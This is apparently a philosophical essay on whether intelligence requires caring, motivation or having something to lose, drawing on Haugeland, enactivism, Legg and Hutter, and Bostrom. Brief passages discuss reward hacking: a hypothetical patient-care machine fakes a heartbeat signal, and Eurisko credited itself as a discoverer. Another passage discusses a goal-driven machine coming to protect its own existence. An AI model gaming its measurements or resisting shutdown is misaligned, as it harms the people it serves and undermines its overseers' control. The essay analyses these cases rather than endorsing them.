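Haugeland thought some stories were harder to understand than ambiguous sentences. Lancaster University retells one about a friend of his whose white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she might have crushed it by moving. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", and they can suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. To choose the right one, a translator has to see that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland argued that only someone with a sense of self, who could be embarrassed too, would see this.

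In *Can a System Be Intelligent if It Never Gives a Damn?*, Edelson (1986) replied that people understand each other's emotions partly by using themselves as models. A machine that did this as well as people do would probably contain a model of a human being, and the model would have emotions. But the machine as a whole wouldn't need emotions, and the model's emotions wouldn't necessarily affect the machine's behaviour. Similarly, an actor can work out how a jealous husband would behave without being jealous. Edelson added that this was a relief, because we might prefer machines without emotions.

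This reply may concede too much, because if the model of a human really had feelings, there would be feelings somewhere in the machine. But predicting embarrassment may not require anything that feels embarrassed, just as a weather model can predict rain without containing any. The example of the actor doesn't settle the matter, because he has presumably felt jealous at some time. Language models are a better test, and they can explain why the story about the rat is funny. Nobody knows for certain whether they feel anything, but there is no sign that they have to feel anything to explain it.

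Lemelin accepts that language models meet the challenges Haugeland set for reading, but denies that they understand anything. In his view, caring changes what the other abilities are, rather than adding one more to them. A bird and an aeroplane do the same thing by different means when they fly, but he thinks a person who reads and a model that processes text are doing different things. But his view gives us no way to identify a text that an uncaring model would be bound to misread. It is therefore mostly a claim about what should be called "understanding", and someone can accept it without expecting machines to be able to do less.

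### Could an indifferent machine be a scientist?

Haugeland's argument from standards has held up better. He thought science differs from superstition because scientists take risks. Their theories rule out some results that their experiments might still produce.

1. In science, theory and observation can clash.
2. Someone indifferent to such clashes wouldn't try to resolve them, and so couldn't be a scientist.
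3. Computers are indifferent to everything.
4. So a computer can't be a scientist.

This would establish the need for motivation, since resolving a clash can take years of effort. Polanyi's argument about passion and persistence was similar.

The reply is that a machine can detect a clash and work on it without caring about it. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof whether or not anything depends on it. A program can compare the predicted positions of the planets with measurements, flag every difference too large to be measurement error, and adjust the theory until those differences disappear. An indifferent person would soon stop, but a program carries on until it finishes or someone stops it. The second premise is therefore true of people but not of machines.

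However, detecting a clash doesn't settle what to change. Uranus didn't move quite as Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the difference, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that position. Mercury's orbit also turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the difference with a new theory of gravity. A program that only checked predictions would have flagged both discrepancies, without showing that the first called for a new planet and the second for a new theory.

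Haugeland distinguished two corresponding kinds of responsibility. Ordinary responsibility means caring whether theory and observation agree, and working within the theory to remove any conflict. A deeper kind means facing the possibility that the whole framework must be abandoned. He thought the deeper kind was personal, because a scientist's sense of who she is depends on her field. In a passage Lemelin quotes, he asked, "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" If this version of the argument succeeds, intelligence requires having something at stake as well as being motivated.

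But having so much at stake could just as easily make a scientist cling to a failing theory. Danger seemed to make the wild orangutans less curious, and a physicist who has built her career on a theory has a reason to look for another explanation like Vulcan that would save it. A machine with no career could drop the theory without losing anything. Haugeland could reply that scientists also shouldn't give up a theory too easily, since Le Verrier was right not to abandon Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Commitment does provide that patience, but so would a rule that demands strong evidence before a change.

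Such a rule is easy to write if the system already has a rival theory. The system could use Schmidhuber's count of bits, which covers both the theory and the data it leaves unexplained, and switch only if the new theory needs clearly fewer bits. But somebody or something has to think of the new theory, and the rule itself never changes. Scientists do sometimes change their rules. Many of Newton's critics thought one thing could move another only by contact, so they objected to gravity acting across empty space. Later physicists dropped that requirement because his theory worked so well.

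*Who cares about a computation?* (Spivak, 2026) gives a good example of why it matters whether a system can question its own rule. Suppose a computer has to look after a patient, and success means detecting a heartbeat. It could succeed by installing a machine that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A nurse who cared about the patient would realise that the sound was no longer evidence of how he was, and would rush to check. For Spivak, caring about something means staying answerable to its actual condition, beyond any particular goal or measurement. Eurisko had the same weakness as the computer when it rewarded H59 for adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

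Adding a measurement of blood oxygen would help, but a system could learn to fake that as well. The nurse tends to keep looking for signs that her measurements are wrong. One could program this to some extent, for example by rewarding a second system for finding cases in which the first one's measurements mislead. Spivak expects people to build machines that care. He thinks the hard part is making a machine want the patient to be well, so that fixing the problem is the easiest way for it to stop being bothered. The machine would need the right kind of motivation, but it wouldn't obviously need to be able to suffer or die.

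Shakeri is more pessimistic and argues that AI systems have nothing in them that could question the goals they optimise. One could test part of Haugeland's argument by training a model only on physics written before 1915 and giving it the measurements of Mercury's orbit. If the model kept proposing new planets, the argument would look stronger. If it proposed a new theory of gravity, it would have given up a framework without obviously caring about anything, but it would still have learned its criterion for a good theory from physicists.

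### Borrowed meanings and borrowed values

Haugeland's related distinction between original and derivative intentionality helps with derived criteria. *Intentionality* is philosophers' word for the way a thought, a sentence or a picture can be about something. A red octagon at a junction means "stop" only because people have given it that meaning, so Haugeland called its intentionality *derivative*. Intentionality that doesn't come from anything else is *original*. He argued that a system has original intentionality only if it can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves, and that this requires something able to take responsibility for its mistakes.

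A derived criterion seems to get its values from people, as a stop sign gets its meaning from them. The weights Gangloff fitted to Mathlib score deep theorems higher because mathematicians value them, much as the sign means "stop" because drivers treat it that way. But the comparison fails in two ways.

The meaning of a sign depends on what people continue to do. A red octagon would mean "go" if everyone agreed tomorrow that it did. Once a criterion is in a program, it no longer depends on its source in this way. A program with Gangloff's weights would keep ranking deep theorems first even if every mathematician lost interest in depth.

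The other difference is that preferences can come from something that has none, as when natural selection gave Harlow's monkeys their liking for puzzles. Meaning seems to need an original source, because if every meaning came from some other meaning, it would be puzzling how anything came to mean anything. Dennett used evolution to argue that even human intentionality is derivative, since our genes "designed" us for their own survival. If he was right, the distinction between original and derivative intentionality doesn't separate people from machines.

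Haugeland's test for responsibility was whether someone can tell the difference between what she has been told to do and what she ought to do. He pointed out that a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. An obvious reply is that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is also following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland called this reply "absurd, and even vile", which isn't an argument against it. Still, this part of the distinction does apply to values. A student who comes to reject her supervisor's taste passes the test, a program with fixed weights fails it, and a program that revised its weights based on what its theorems led to would be somewhere in between.

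### What a living thing needs

Another tradition starts with life instead of language or science. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living thing as a system that constantly produces its own parts, and thought that living was already a kind of cognition. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, developed this idea into a theory of mind called *enactivism*. On this view, things have meaning only in relation to an organism and its needs. Sugar, for example, is food only because organisms such as bacteria need it.

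In a 2019 paper, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who described Elliot, noted that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked whose goals these are. They proposed building robots out of soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots would be easy to damage and would have to look after themselves. They hoped such machines would have something equivalent to feelings and would cope better with changing surroundings.

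1. Nothing is good or bad in itself, only good or bad for something.
2. Things can be good or bad for a system only if it has to keep itself going and could fail.
3. An intelligent system must be able to tell what is good or bad for it.
4. So an intelligent system must be able to fail to keep itself going.

The most direct argument for stakes appeals to survival. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just one long and difficult goal in a changing environment. If living things became intelligent because survival was difficult, another goal of similar difficulty could do the same for a machine. They agree that an intelligent system needs a way to rank situations as better or worse, but argue that outside feedback can provide it.

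Ma and Narayanan give the example of a language model, running on a server, that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It can write and sell software, compare which kinds of work pay best, and ask a human helper to pass identity checks, but the helper contributes no ideas. They assume that computing and electricity cost almost nothing, so losing money would be bad for the project but wouldn't threaten the model's existence. If such a system could do the work, the second premise would be wrong, or at least irrelevant to what the system could achieve. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in machines with bodies, because a rich enough artificial environment is hard to build.

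The argument from life also doesn't easily explain interests that have little to do with survival. A bacterium's need for sugar explains why sugar matters to it, but it is hard to see how a bodily need would explain why Hardy preferred the theorem that √2 is irrational to the fact about 153. An enactivist can say that people build new concerns on top of their bodily ones, with the help of language and culture. This is plausible, but then the need to stay alive is no longer what guides a mathematician's choices.

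"Care" can also mean much less than having something to lose. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues, 2022) calls care the driver of intelligence. It treats care as concern with relieving stress, which is roughly the gap between how things are and how they should be for the system. It compares minds by how far their goals reach in space and time. A bacterium deals with the sugar around it over the next few minutes, while a person can worry about a distant country or a century she won't live to see. This is a useful way to compare very different creatures, but a thermostat also acts to close a gap between the actual and the right temperature. Care in this sense therefore amounts to motivation at most, and the argument that intelligence requires having something to lose needs something stronger.

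### Does having something to lose help?

It is easier to test whether stakes are useful than whether intelligence requires them. In *Need is all you need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven trained small neural networks to recognise pictures of digits and clothes. In some networks, each classification could raise or lower the network's learning rate, so a bad choice could damage its ability to learn. When the experimenters kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was largest when the labels changed fastest.

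This is close to the comparison that seemed hard to set up, between two systems that differ only in whether they can lose something. But only the vulnerable networks had a learning rate that responded to events. Engineers often adjust learning rates automatically because it improves learning, and nobody thinks this gives the network something to lose. To test whether the changing learning rate alone explains the result, one could give an ordinary network the same changes at the same moments, regardless of its choices.

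Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, explain how the risk of death might lead to general intelligence. An agent that wants to survive in an unpredictable world should keep its options open. The technical measure of this is *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. In a simple world without chance, it is

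empowerment = log₂(number of different situations the agent can bring about in a given time)

An agent that can reach eight different places has an empowerment of 3 bits. In a dead end where it can reach only two, it has 1 bit. A dead agent can't change anything, so only one outcome is left, and its empowerment is 0. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that keeping one's options open for a long time requires knowing what causes what, and that this knowledge, unlike tricks for a single task, is useful in new situations. They also argue that agents who depend on each other have a reason to protect each other's options.

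Their account explains why vulnerable creatures would want general knowledge. But a programmer could tell any system to maximise empowerment, even one with backup copies that nobody intends to delete. And an agent with many options still needs a reason to choose one. Maximising empowerment would lead an agent to learn a flexible branch of mathematics rather than a narrow one, but it wouldn't determine which theorem the agent should prove.

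Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, describe an agent that must satisfy three needs to stay "alive" in a simple virtual world. They designed it to "give a damn" in Haugeland's sense, and contrast it with a language model, whose survival doesn't depend on whether its answers are right. Meeting one need doesn't make up for another, just as an animal in a burning building can't make up for a lack of oxygen by cooling down, so the agent has to track each need separately and decide which is most urgent. Solms and colleagues think that feelings do this in animals, and that a system built the right way would feel something too.

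They also say that their agent is similar in many ways to any program that learns to play a computer game. Game characters have run out of food and health for decades, and a player can always start again. If a designer can restart the agent, it isn't clear that the agent has lost anything by "dying". The agent is useful for showing that a program can balance several needs, but it doesn't establish that intelligence depends on having them.

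Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, offer a reason why animals might need a kind of awareness that machines could do without. When an animal plans, it imagines possible futures with some of the brain circuits it uses to see and hear. Those circuits can also trigger automatic reactions. If an animal couldn't distinguish a leopard it imagined from one in front of it, it would run away every time it planned a route past the leopard's tree. So it has to be aware of what is happening here and now. An engineer can keep a machine's simulations separate from its reactions, so Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that a machine could reach any level of intelligence without this awareness.

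Their conclusion bears only indirectly on felt concern, because knowing which leopard is real is different from feeling afraid of it. But the same reasoning may apply to fear. Evolution had to build planning on top of older reactions, and its solution to a problem needn't be the only one. The argument from life often moves from how intelligence arose to what it requires, and that step needs a separate defence.

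### A formula for intelligence

The last argument is that intelligence requires caring by definition. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected many definitions and summed them up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. A system can't achieve goals unless it has some.
3. To have a goal is to care how things turn out.
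4. So an intelligent system must care how things turn out.

The reply is that Legg and Hutter's definition requires only a very thin kind of goal. Their formula makes this clear:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything a computer could simulate, such as a maze or a game of chess, and it gives the agent a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

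Suppose there were only three environments.

| | Bits | Weight | Reward for agent A | Reward for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Complex | 8 | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/32 + 0.1/256, or about 0.129, and agent B about 0.094. A counts as more intelligent because the simplest environment has so much weight, even though B does better in the other two. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, and no general method can calculate K, so nobody can work out an exact score for a real system.

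The reward is a selection criterion, since it ranks what the agent does, and the formula would be empty without it. But it comes from the environment, and the agent doesn't have to want it. An endless list that gave the best action for every possible history would get the highest possible score without wanting anything. The formula doesn't refer to feelings either. Some environments can include "death", where a wrong move ends all further reward, but this only lowers V and doesn't require anything to happen to the agent itself.

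So the argument shows only that a selection criterion is needed, and its third premise is true only if "care" means no more than having one. The formula also measures how well an agent pursues goals it is given, not whether it can find good ones. Even if the formula included an environment where mathematicians reward the agent for asking good questions, the agent would be pursuing the mathematicians' criterion for a good question.

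Whether intelligence requires caring depends on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan quote the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1958 defined it partly as the capacity "to act purposefully". On that definition intelligence requires purposes, but only because the definition includes them.

### Intelligence with strange goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a very intelligent machine could have the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a very intelligent system whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

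If this thesis is true, intelligence doesn't require caring about anything in particular. People sometimes take it to show that intelligence doesn't require caring at all, but the paperclip machine has a goal and pursues it relentlessly. A machine could prove theorems better than any human and use this ability only to find more refactorable numbers. Mathematicians therefore can't assume that a system will share their taste just because it is good at mathematics.

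Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Someone like Haugeland, who thinks that intelligence includes judging which ends are worth pursuing, would reject the orthogonality thesis. He could say that a machine that never judged whether paperclips were worth making lacked an important part of intelligence. He and Bostrom would disagree about the word "intelligence", but might agree completely about what the machine would do.

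In the argument from life, enactivists derive goals from the need to survive. Bostrom reversed the order, pointing out that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to survive. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, can't make them once it is switched off. An intelligent machine might therefore come to protect its own existence even if it had no such need at the start. Having something to lose would then be a result of its goals and intelligence rather than a condition for them.

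The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman questioned a different assumption, that every motive must aim at some reward. In a 2009 essay he argued that evolution could have given animals mechanisms that work like reflexes but produce motives instead of movements. For example, an animal might see an unfamiliar object and acquire the goal of taking it apart. It doesn't expect food or pleasure, and it may get neither. The mechanism persists because it led the animal's ancestors to learn things that later proved useful, though the animal doesn't know this.

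Sloman's mechanism would explain why Harlow's monkeys kept opening a puzzle with nothing inside. A programmer could build a similar mechanism for mathematics. Whenever the system came across two definitions from different fields that picked out the same examples, it would acquire the goal of finding out why, and would work on it without a prompt. The system would be motivated in the sense used here, but would have nothing to lose and perhaps no feelings. So motivation doesn't seem to require stakes, at least if Sloman's mechanism is possible, and there is no obvious reason it shouldn't be.

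Part of this debate is about words. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* points out the irony that people once denied that animals had minds because animals couldn't calculate, and now deny that machines have minds because machines lack the emotions that animals have. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman wrote that arguing about whether machines "really" understand is arguing about definitions, though an ethical question remains. Sloman's point applies well to Lemelin's view and to Legg and Hutter's formula, but less well to Haugeland's argument about frameworks, because whether an indifferent machine can recognise that its own standards have failed is a question about what the machine can do.
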